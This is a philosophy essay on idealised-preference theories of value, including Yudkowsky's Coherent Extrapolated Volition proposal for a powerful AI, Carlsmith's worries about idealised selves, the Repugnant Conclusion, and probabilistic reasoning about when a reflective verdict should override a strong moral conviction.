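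Firth's theory doesn't quite fit the formula, because the observer needn't resemble *A*. A planter and a slave would consult the same observer, who has no stake in the plantation. But for Firth, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would react against it. If some would and others wouldn't, the act is neither right nor wrong. Brandt doubted that all ideal observers would react alike. He had found what looked like a basic moral disagreement between the Hopi and other Americans.

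Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose a woman avoids all dogs because one bit her when she was small. She thinks vividly and repeatedly about how seldom dogs bite, while nobody praises her, threatens her or uses loaded language. By Brandt's standard, her fear was irrational if it fades and is rational if it survives, however odd its origin. A cruel desire that survives the same process is also rational by this standard.

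Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. The standard is what the fully informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, which can differ from what he would want for himself. The fully informed Lonnie has no use for a guidebook, since he already knows everything in it, but he would want the actual Lonnie to have one. This account covers only what is good for Lonnie. To judge whether an act is morally right, Railton counts the interests of everyone affected equally.

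Lewis thought that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't desires it without valuing it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions Smith's objection that Lewis and others who start from people's desires have no reason to give a desire about desires more authority than a stronger ordinary one. Smith's own version avoids this problem by relying on the strong assumption that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he thinks, nobody has moral reasons of the kind we ordinarily suppose.

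### Humanity's extrapolated wishes

All these versions are theories about what value, rationality or morality is. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses the same idea to propose a goal for a very powerful AI, so someone could accept the proposal without accepting the formula. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents the proposal as an alternative to programming an AI with what people currently think they want.

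Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

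The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. Agreement depends on how strongly and consistently people want something, as well as how many people want it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference among 60%.

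Some extrapolated wishes deserve less trust than others. Yudkowsky calls a person's volition "spread" when it is unpredictable, "muddled" when it contradicts itself, and "distant" when it would be hard to explain to the person now. He wants these defects to weaken the case for doing something much more than the case against doing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but Yudkowsky thinks it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

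Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building such rules in. He came to see the whole procedure as a starting point, meant mainly to find out which procedure people would prefer, which might be entirely different. Different starting points might then lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live.

Everyone alive now would take part. Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating each person separately, partly because a six-month-old doesn't want to become an ordinary adult, so a procedure that consulted only the infant's own mind might turn it into something else. But including everyone is also a moral choice. Yudkowsky defends it by asking what advice he and a group of religious extremists would give each other if each were building such a machine and feared being wrong. Neither could expect the other to follow their holy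 book or their politics, but both could recommend consulting wiser versions of themselves and of everyone else. The argument works only with extremists who already doubt themselves. It also leaves open whether anyone should check the extrapolated result before the machine acts on it.

### Why idealise at all?

If idealised reflection sets the standard of value, a person can be mistaken about values even without independent moral facts. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot with no experiences. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way, so he is mistaken by a standard that comes entirely from him. Other mistakes don't involve a false belief. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, and if idealisation removes desires that people reject, it removes hers.

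The same feature leaves nothing outside the procedure to check it against, so we can't call one procedure more accurate than another. David Enoch makes this an objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He observes that it makes sense to change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If its reading *determined* the time, whatever it showed would be correct, even with a dying battery. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this position. They say that our responses make things valuable, so it is unclear why they should want to improve our responses first. He suspects that they idealise because unimproved desires give implausible answers. But that isn't enough reason on its own, because many theories could be adjusted to give plausible answers.

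Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order and let the person rinse their mouth between flavours, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. They could do this without knowing or caring which flavour wins. They are trying to show the person accurately what each flavour is like, and there doesn't have to be a further fact about which flavour is best.

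Sobel thinks idealisation does the same for larger choices. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Subjectivists who think people benefit from getting what they want therefore have their own reason to prefer informed desires. Sobel adds that a philosopher trying to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose a standard whose verdicts are so hard to predict.

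Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if the reply succeeds, it justifies improving only people's information and imagination. It gives no reason to make them calm, coherent or impartial. Harriet already knows exactly what her colleague's suffering would be like, and most of the cases that draw people to idealising subjectivism are more like hers than like Alfred's.

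Subjectivists can also admit that they are changing the subject. They might say that people ordinarily assume independent moral facts when they talk about value, that there are no such facts, and that idealised attitudes are the best replacement. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, and that Enoch concedes his own objection doesn't work against this version.

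In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako defends this kind of revision and compares values with colours. Suppose that being red is just a matter of how things look to people. We can still say a tomato is red when it looks black under blue light, because we judge its colour by how it looks in daylight. So response-dependence doesn't rule out idealisation.

Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to this kind of comparison between moral judgement and colour perception. A responsible person weighs many moral considerations to judge what is right, whereas seeing red requires no weighing. People also argue about whether a calm person judges cruelty better than an angry one, but they rarely argue about whether daylight is good light for judging the colour of tomatoes.

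### Could one adviser understand every life?

Sobel defends idealisation against Enoch, but he had earlier doubted that anyone could undergo it. If the idealised adviser has to know what every possible life would be like, they must know what a first kiss is like in each of them. But someone who has experienced a thousand kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody would. We could make the adviser forget each life before living the next, then restore all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then recall each first kiss as someone who remembers a thousand others, and it isn't obvious that they would still know how much it mattered.

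Connie Rosati raised a deeper version of the problem. People experience a life through their own character and values, so the adviser would need a nun's faith to know what her life is like for her, and would then have to lose that faith to know what an atheist's life is like. Rosati doubts that any single point of view would let one person appreciate both lives and compare them fairly. She also asks why the actual person should accept advice from someone so changed.

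If the planter spent a month working in his own cane fields, he would know throughout that he could leave, which is a large part of what his slaves' lives lacked. If he forgot that he could leave, he would understand those lives better, but he couldn't compare them with his own while he was there. He might never manage a perfect comparison, but even a poor attempt would teach him something, and Lewis requires only the fullest acquaintance possible.

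The adviser may also judge ordinary lives badly because they know so much. Sobel worried that a fully informed self might see our present condition as we would see life after a serious brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead. He still considers informed-desire theories of well-being the most plausible available.

### The enlarged self and the dangerous novel

Carlsmith illustrates the distance between a person and their adviser by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. He thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-travelled human. This enlarged self shows him an ideal world, made up of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human concept describes. The enlarged self says it is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is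 "no".

Suppose Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and the enlarged Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. The enlarged Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or the process may have replaced Carlsmith's values with alien ones. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about distant volitions. He could imagine handing the world over to wishes he didn't understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

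The same difficulty arises on a human scale. Imagine a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. You may now think the novel would brainwash you, but after reading it you would think it had shown you a more compelling way to live. You can't determine which view is correct just by predicting your reaction, so you can't tell whether your idealised self should have read the book.

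A realist could in principle say that the novel gives its readers insight if egoism is true and manipulates them if it isn't. Idealising subjectivists need some other way to tell insight from manipulation, because on their view what you should value depends on whether reading the novel is part of the right procedure.

One possible sign of manipulation is that the influence would have worked whatever its message was. A hypnotic pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything shows this sign. But so does the way people come to love their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. And the novel doesn't show it, because it works only through what it says about egoism.

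### Three ways to choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers choosing an idealisation procedure independently of anyone's attitudes, based on the person's actual attitudes, or based on the attitudes they would have after idealisation. He finds problems with all three options.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Once a person knows all the facts, what they value is up to them. But if facts alone don't determine what people should want, more facts won't settle their internal conflicts. Someone torn between loyalty and fairness may learn every fact about both and still be torn. They also need a way to balance simple principles against convincing judgements, and we saw in the formal model of reflective equilibrium that different weights can lead to opposite verdicts. Borrowing the weights that work best in science wouldn't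 help subjectivists, because they don't believe in an independent moral truth that could be simple.

The result of idealisation may also depend on the order in which the idealised self encounters ideas, just as first reactions to trolley cases depend on the order in which the cases are presented. Requiring the idealised self to read every book doesn't remove this problem, because the books still have to be read in some order. Ten formative books can be read in 3,628,800 orders. Perhaps nearly all of these lead to the same values, but someone who reads an egoist novel first may interpret the other nine books as an egoist would.

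It is also strange to imagine some creatures with full information. We could ask what an ant would value if it knew everything, and imagine enhancing it into an enormously intelligent being. Few people would think that this being had discovered what the ant really wants. Humans start much closer to full information than ants do, but Carlsmith is unsure why the exercise would be valid for us if it isn't for ants.

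If facts about the world don't determine which procedure for reflection to use, perhaps the person reflecting can choose one. Yudkowsky does something like this when he asks what we would want if we were closer to the people we wish we were. But people can be as confused about how to reflect as about anything else. Someone might choose one way of settling their values when in a good mood and another after reading a different book, with no underlying plan that we could extend.

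Relying on people's actual preferences about reflection also makes those preferences infallible, because they are the standard for assessing all other preferences and there is no further standard for assessing them. A planter in 1750 might sincerely have preferred a way of reflecting that excluded anything a slave said, and by this standard he would have had no reason to change it. Ordinary reflection is more flexible, because if you discover that your favourite method would make you give up something you cherish, you can take that as a reason to doubt the method.

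To say that the planter wouldn't want to reflect that way if he were better informed is to appeal to his idealised attitudes. We would then have to say how to idealise him before we could ask which idealisation he would choose. This is circular in the same way as the problem of the group that needed a voting rule to choose between voting rules.

### When a procedure approves of itself

Some procedures avoid the circularity in one respect, because the person who comes out of them approves of them. But this approval is easy to get. You could read the egoist novel, avoid it, or let somebody rewire your brain so that you care only about making paperclips, and in each case you might approve of the choice afterwards.

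| Procedure | Values afterwards | Would that person choose this procedure for you? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the novel | Egoism | Yes, since it opened their eyes |
| Avoid the novel | Altruism | Yes, since it protected them |
| Rewire the brain | Making paperclips | Yes, since it leads to more paperclips |

All three procedures pass even though they lead to incompatible values, so passing is little evidence for any of them. Failing would be more informative, because a procedure that turned people into altruists who thought nobody should go through it would be defective by its own standard.

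A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. This would rule out the rewiring, because an altruist wouldn't agree to it. Carlsmith considers the approach reasonable in practice, but errors can accumulate over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of including a change that the person would have refused if they had noticed it, the chance of at least one such change in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

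More checking would help, but it is hard to say how much is enough. Suppose someone defines what is valuable for you as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, while another ten check every step. You could fairly ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or a second set of checkers to check the first. A realist can stop for practical reasons, because the result is only an estimate of the moral truth. But idealising subjectivists hold that the result is the truth about what you should value, so stopping for practical reasons makes that truth arbitrary.

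Even an ideally informed person might have no standard left to guide their choice. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have it. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do, so at some point you have to choose without trying to match a standard. Carlsmith therefore thinks that people partly create their values as they reflect, and that their hypothetical selves are better regarded as advisers than as authorities.

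### What most of the possible selves agree on

These problems would matter less if different procedures led to the same values, but nobody knows whether they would. Carlsmith's fallback requires much less agreement. He thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would torture cats or devote everything to eating bricks, so he can say that doing either would be a mistake for him, even though they disagree about what would be best. Many useful concepts are vague in this way. For example, some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair it takes not to be.

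Suppose three of a woman's possible selves rank what she might spend her life on.

- *Self 1:* music, then wilderness, then medicine.
- *Self 2:* wilderness, then medicine, then music.
- *Self 3:* medicine, then music, then wilderness.

All three idealised selves rank torturing cats last, so they give her a clear answer about that. They disagree about the rest, and voting doesn't settle it, because two out of three prefer music to wilderness, two prefer wilderness to medicine, and two prefer medicine to music. Carlsmith's own example of preferences that idealisation should correct is also circular. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she keeps paying to swap her holiday tickets. Even if idealisation removes a circle like hers from one person's preferences, it can return when that person consults several idealised selves.

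Partial agreement may therefore be better at ruling out options than at choosing among the rest, which fits Yudkowsky's view that warnings should need less agreement than positive demands. Its results also depend on which selves count as plausible. The woman could probably find some process that would make her enjoy torturing cats, but Carlsmith would presumably exclude a self produced by brainwashing. To exclude such selves in general, he would need to distinguish insight from manipulation, which was hard to do in the case of the egoist novel. Obvious cases don't need a precise distinction, but slavery wasn't an obvious case to the planter in 1750, who might have excluded any self that his slaves had persuaded.

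### Coherent but abhorrent agents

Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who knows all the facts, is perfectly consistent, and aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. The planter may have depended on false beliefs about the people he enslaved, but this Caligula has no false beliefs to correct. If idealising someone means only making them informed and coherent, then other people's suffering is valuable for him, and he isn't making a mistake when he tortures them.

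Derek Parfit's example involves only a man's own suffering. The man cares about pleasure and pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational. Sharon Street disagrees. She thinks the example seems worse than it is because people haven't imagined it in enough detail.

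*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguishes two ways to fill in the case, and then proposes another. In her first version, the man's preferences change at midnight, so that he suddenly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, with the earlier ones trying to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. In her second version, he doesn't mind the pain even while it is happening. This makes him very unusual, but it is less clear that he has chosen anything bad for himself.

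Street treats Caligula similarly. She thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own values and what follows from them, so she accepts that he would have reason to torture people. But she thinks readers tend to picture a human tyrant, who would also want company, admiration and safety, and whose cruelty would conflict with some of these desires. Gibbard's Caligula has no such desires, and Street thinks that if we really imagine him, he seems more like a creature from another planet than a wicked man. Her view doesn't require anyone to tolerate him, because everyone else has their own reasons to stop him.

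This makes Caligula less troubling, but he may not be the hardest case. The aristocrat in the letter Tocqueville quoted loved her daughter but approved when her neighbours went to the gallows. She is recognisably human, and someone like her might still care just as selectively after learning every fact and removing every inconsistency. We don't know how many people would. If some would, Street has to say that they are not mistaken to care so little about their neighbours.

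Other philosophers deny that a coherent Caligula is possible. Christine Korsgaard argues that whenever people pursue a goal because they have chosen it, they treat their own capacity to choose as valuable. She thinks consistency then requires them to value the same capacity in everyone, so Caligula contradicts himself when he destroys it in others. The weak point is the step from oneself to others, because Caligula can agree that his victims have as much reason to value their own capacity to choose as he has to value his, and still not value theirs.

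A subjectivist could instead add impartiality to the procedure, as Firth did. Caligula's own desires would then be irrelevant, and an ideal observer with otherwise normal human responses would presumably condemn him. But this raises Enoch's question again of why we should idealise in that way. If we answer that impartial people are better judges of right and wrong, we seem to assume that there is something for them to judge correctly. Caligula could also ask why the observer's reaction gives *him* a reason to stop.

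Another reply appeals to the meaning of "wrong". If the word refers to what the speaker's idealised self would reject, our claim that Caligula's tortures are wrong is true. Lewis's "we" allows something like this. But Caligula's claim that they are right is also true. Carlsmith thinks such replies don't change the basic picture, since Caligula still isn't mistaken by his own standard.

Realists can say, as most people want to, that Caligula is wrong about what matters, however coherent he is. They still can't persuade him, because by hypothesis no fact or argument he accepts would change his mind. They also need to explain how people come to recognise moral truths that he misses, which Street's evolutionary argument makes difficult.

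A realist who believes that ideal reflection always leads to the truth must also accept that a perfectly reflective Caligula can't exist and that people's values would converge under ideal reflection, as Smith supposes. If reflection can miss the truth, a realist could reflect as well as anyone can and still end up with values as mistaken as Caligula's. Carlsmith notes that reflecting would still be her best chance of being right, because she has no other method.

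## Whether to accept a verdict that present values reject

Reflection may be a person's best chance of finding out what is right, but it might also lead them to a verdict they find monstrous. In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky raises this problem with what he calls a horrible job interview question for people who want to help build a safe AI: "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" He then asks those who answer no when else they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who answer yes how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

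He then imagines you find a stone tablet with the true morality written on it, and it reads "Pain Is Good". He asks what you would have hoped to read there, and suggests that maybe you should just do that.

Yudkowsky thinks people set aside their own moral judgement too easily. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua at Jericho, in which the Israelites kill everyone in the city, and 66% of the children approved. He gave another 168 children a version that replaced Joshua with a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% approved. Some of the difference may come from the children's loyalty to their own people, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of religious authority. Yudkowsky suspects that the word "morality" can have the same effect as the word "God".

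One commenter on the post calls this "an incredibly dangerous argument", because people could use it to ignore any moral argument whose conclusion they dislike. Another would follow the tablet and give up the intuition that pain is bad, as they would any other intuition that turned out to be wrong. The second commenter won't write their own tablet, because a psychopath could do the same.

The interview question stipulates that killing babies is right, but in real life nobody is simply told which moral claims are true. Tamarin's children had only a text and a claim about whose orders Joshua was following. Someone who has finished a process of reflection has a verdict and some reason to trust the process. The practical question is therefore how good the evidence for a horrible moral claim must be before a person should believe it.

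### From ten people to ten thousand

Philosophers have argued over a less gruesome example since 1984, when Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. It is the claim that for any large population of people with very good lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

A simple argument with small numbers leads to this conclusion. Ten people each have a welfare of 100, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. Ninety more people then come into existence, each with a welfare of 5. Their lives are worth living and they take nothing from the original ten, so adding them doesn't seem to make the world worse. Next, everyone's welfare is set to 15. The ten lose a great deal, but the ninety have three times as much as before, everyone is equal, and both total and average welfare are higher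 than before the levelling. The same two steps can then be repeated.

| | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Add | 10 at 100 and 90 at 5 | 1,450 | 14.5 |
| Level | 100 at 15 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Add | 100 at 15 and 900 at 1 | 2,400 | 2.4 |
| Level | 1,000 at 2.5 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| Add | 1,000 at 2.5 and 9,000 at 0.1 | 3,400 | 0.34 |
| Level | 10,000 at 0.35 | 3,500 | 0.35 |

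If adding people never makes the world worse and equalizing their welfare always makes it better, then a world of ten thousand people with welfare of 0.35 each seems better than a world of ten people with welfare of 100 each.

This argument has a small gap, because an addition that isn't worse may not be better either. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, closes it by also making the original people better off. In the example, we could raise the ten people to 101 while adding the ninety. The total is then 1,460 and the average 14.6, so levelling everyone to 15 still increases both.

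### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who also argues for realism from worldwide liberalisation. They think it seems repugnant because people misjudge it. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways this could happen. People have trouble grasping very large numbers and seeing how small amounts add up. They may imagine themselves in each of the two populations and prefer the one where they would be happier. They may also think of a life barely worth living as bad, when by definition it is slightly good.

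Parfit agrees that people sometimes misjudge large numbers, for example when they consider what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he thinks we don't need to imagine any particular number to understand the claim that *no* number of such lives would be enough.

In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), Tännsjö also argues that repugnance counts against a theory only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. Parfit was much less troubled by a world of people who each live for one ecstatic hour than by a world of creatures whose only pleasures are like those of lizards basking in the sun. But a theory that only adds up welfare implies both, and it's unclear why the harmless instance should stop the repugnant one from counting against the theory.

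Parfit accepts the addition and rejects the levelling. In his own example, levelling lowers some people's welfare from 200 to 2, and he assumes that nobody at 2 has any art, science, deep love or friendship. He thinks the loss of the best things in life can make a world worse even if total welfare goes up and everyone becomes equal.

He had more trouble with a version that uses smaller steps. It starts with people at 100, raises them to 101, adds a million times as many people at 95, and levels everyone to 99. The best-off people lose only two points, so it is hard to say that anything precious has gone. Repeating this many times still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

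Parfit answers that many things are only roughly comparable. A doctor's life might be neither better nor worse for you than a fairly successful writer's or a slightly more successful writer's, even though the second writer's life is better than the first's. So a series of options can get worse overall although no option is worse than the one before it. Parfit claims that the levelled world at 99 is not better than the unequal one, only roughly as good. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but he accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible. He holds that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion.

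Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, seems to contradict this. He says his earlier self made a mistake, because people can't justifiably reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". The two papers are still roughly consistent, because he objects only to rejecting arguments "merely" on that ground, and in each paper he offers a replacement for the principle he rejects. His 2017 replacement is that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. This lets him prefer a million people at welfare level 1,000 to a hundred billion people at level 1, although the larger population has a hundred times the total welfare. He admits that this principle alone won't stop the more complicated arguments.

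The career examples are good evidence that rough comparability exists. They are much weaker evidence that it exists between a world at 99 and a nearly identical one, and for that claim Parfit relies almost entirely on his conviction about the conclusion.

Other ways of avoiding the verdict have their own problems. One is to hold that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 10, and makes the world worse if it is below. Adding ninety people at 5 then counts as 90 × (5 − 10) = −450. Adding four people in torment at −100 counts as 4 × (−100 − 10) = −440, so on this view it is better to add the people in torment. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

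Another way to avoid the conclusion is to judge worlds by average welfare, but as Zuber and colleagues point out, this gives similar results once we include people whose lives we can't affect, such as people in the past. If a thousand past people each had a welfare of 1, adding ten people at 100 would bring the average to 1.98, while adding a thousand at 5 would bring it to 3.

Zuber and colleagues' paper is a joint statement by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other features also matter and may be grounds for choosing between theories. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true, and they disagree about why their shared claims hold. Some doubt the intuition against the conclusion, while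 others doubt that "a life worth living" is defined well enough for anyone to judge.

Some of them also think the conclusion may never affect a real decision. In Parfit's version with small steps, going from 100 to 1 takes 99 steps, each of which multiplies the population by about a million. The final population is therefore about 10⁵⁹⁴ times the original, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A person might reasonably give more weight to a theory's implications for choices that people could face.

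Nobody surveyed the field for this statement, so it doesn't show what most experts think. But it is good evidence that a moral conviction can feel decisive to many careful people but not to many others.

### Weighing premises against a conviction

To use Parfit's rule, we have to compare how confident we are in an argument's premises with how confident we are that its conclusion is false. G. E. Moore made the same comparison when he answered sceptics about knowledge. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, quotes Moore's reply to an argument with four assumptions. Moore was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the assumptions was true, let alone all four.

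Consider an argument for a verdict that someone finds monstrous. It has five independent premises, and they think each is 90% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Considered alone, the argument makes the verdict more likely than not.

But the person also has a conviction that contradicts the premises taken together. Let *c* be their confidence in the conviction and *q* the probability that all the premises are true, both estimated before they noticed the conflict and treated as independent. The conviction and all five premises can't be true together, so we remove that possibility and rescale the rest:

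new confidence in the conviction = *c*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *cq*).

If they were 99% confident in the conviction, the argument should lower their confidence only to about 98%. If they were 70% confident, the same argument should lower it to about 49%, so they should now think the conviction slightly less likely than not to be true.

The person with the firm conviction doesn't have to know which premise is false. Their confidence in each premise falls from 90% to about 76%, so they can still think each one is probably true while being almost sure that at least one is false. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, compares this to splitting a restaurant bill. If three friends independently work out that everyone owes $18.62 and a fourth gets $16.27, you can reasonably believe the three without finding the fourth's mistake. He adds that you should suspend judgement if the evidence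 on each side is nearly equal, as it is for the person at 49%.

These figures depend on the premises being independent. If they all rest on the same intuition and are true or false together, the probability that all five are true is 0.9, and the firm conviction falls to about 91%. For the same reason, we can't dismiss the Repugnant Conclusion by counting steps. Someone who adds and levels three times uses the same two premises each time, so the six steps are not six separate risks.

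Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that some moral convictions survive any sceptical argument because they have better support than its combined premises. McPherson's example of a likely candidate is that torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong. Eric Sampson defends this approach against philosophers who hold that no moral claim is true and who use debunking arguments to explain why such convictions seem so credible. But most people who refuse a verdict are answering another moral argument rather than a denial of all morality, and the premises of that argument may include convictions nearly as strong as their own.

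### When a reliable process disagrees

A person may be unable to follow the argument for a verdict and may know only that it came from a process of reflection that is usually right. They can then treat the verdict as they would testimony.

For a yes-or-no question, if the process is right with probability *r* whichever answer is true, its verdict changes the odds like this:

odds on the verdict afterwards = odds on the verdict before × *r* / (1 − *r*).

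If someone is 99% confident that slavery is wrong, and a process that is right 99 times in 100 concludes that it is permissible, their confidence should fall to 50%. To see why, take 10,000 moral convictions, each held with 99% confidence by someone who is right about 99% of such things. Of these, 9,900 are true and 100 are false. The process will correctly contradict 99 of the false ones and mistakenly contradict 99 of the true ones, so when it contradicts a conviction of this kind, it is wrong half the time.

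Here is how much confidence in a conviction remains after a process contradicts it.

| Confidence before | Process right 90% of the time | Process right 99% of the time | Process right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A verdict should change a person's mind only if the process that produced it is more reliable than the person is certain of the conviction it contradicts. The process also has to be that reliable on questions of the same kind as the one in dispute. It could be right 99% of the time overall because most questions are easy, but be right much less often when it gives an answer that nearly everybody finds monstrous.

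If a second process returned the same verdict and was also right 99% of the time, the odds would be 99 to 1 in favour of the verdict. This holds only if the two processes make mistakes independently, which they probably wouldn't if both started from the same society's moral views.

Even a correct verdict might not give the person who accepts it moral knowledge. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, argues that the kind of reasons that justify relying on ordinary testimony aren't enough for moral knowledge, partly because testimony can't pass on the practical skill of using moral concepts. If he is right, someone who accepted the verdict could believe that slavery is permissible without understanding why, and would be poorly placed to tell which other practices the verdict would excuse.

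### What could show that a process is reliable?

The table is useful only to someone who knows how reliable the process is. A laboratory can measure the reliability of a medical test by trying it on patients whose condition doctors have already established. A test that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of being right about 299 patients in a row, so about 300 correct results in a row would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

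To test a process of moral reflection, we would need about 300 moral questions whose answers we already know, but our present convictions are the only answers we have. Suppose that 95% of them are true. A process that is always right would then give a different answer from ours on 15 of the 300 questions, and we would count those as mistakes. A process that copied our convictions, including the false ones, would get a perfect score, so if we chose by score, we would choose it over the process that is always right.

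We would be least able to question the answers we felt most sure about. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky finds it easy to imagine a wiser civilisation that counts chimpanzees as people and condemns us for how we treated them, because he is already unsure about chimpanzees. It is much harder to imagine being wrong about something that has never seemed doubtful.

We could instead test the process on subjects such as mathematics, where people can check the answers. This would catch careless reasoning, but a process could be excellent at mathematics and start from terrible moral premises. We could also look for inconsistencies such as circular preferences, as a commenter on the same post suggests. These can show that a set of ideals has gone wrong without showing which part to change. A process that failed this check would deserve less trust, but an evil process could pass.

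A harder test is to give the process only the moral views and facts that people had in 1750 and see whether it condemns slavery. A process that only copied those views would fail, since most of them would favour slavery or ignore it. We would still be judging the answer by our own conviction, but one we are especially sure of. There are few such cases in history, nowhere near 300, and even these are not independent, because societies have borrowed moral improvements from one another. Passing would show that the process can correct some large mistakes, but not that it is right 99% of the time.

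In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight thinks that every way of choosing between moral principles relies on somebody's judgement, and that critics who demand one that doesn't are asking for something no method can provide. That is a fair defence of reflective equilibrium against its rivals. But a person who is 99% confident in a conviction should give it up only if the method that rejects it reaches a specific, high level of reliability, and nobody knows how to establish that level without relying on the convictions in dispute.

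### The slaveholder's refusal

A planter in 1750 could have used the same reasoning. If he was 99% sure that slavery was permissible, and an abolitionist gave him five premises that he considered each 90% likely, he could still be 98% sure. He would also have trusted any process less if it condemned slavery.

McPherson imagines presenting our best arguments for equality to ordinary people in a society where extreme racial and sexual inequality was common sense. He strongly suspects that they could not reasonably keep their old views once they understood the arguments. If so, the planter calculated correctly, but the 99% confidence he started with was too high. A person's confidence is some evidence that they have good reasons, but it can also come from wishful thinking. Kelly and McGrath's example of a calm, confident belief in random killing shows that someone can be very confident without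 good reasons.

Anyone who would refuse the verdict that a society may enslave a small minority needs a reason to trust their own conviction more than the planter's. McPherson suggests judging how well supported a belief is by our confidence in it, whether people without philosophical training share it, how many other beliefs would have to change if it were false, how well it fits with our best examples of knowledge, and how easily someone could debunk it.

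*Independent support.* The planter could cite scripture, the law, ancient philosophers and nearly everyone he knew. But these sources had influenced one another, and in a slave society people like him largely controlled the law and respectable opinion. He could claim common sense was on his side only by leaving out the slaves, who outnumbered people like him on most Caribbean islands. People who now condemn slavery belong to many religions and political traditions, and include descendants of both slaves and slaveholders. Condemnation of slavery has broader support than the planter's view had, but these groups have influenced one another too, so we can't say exactly how much broader.

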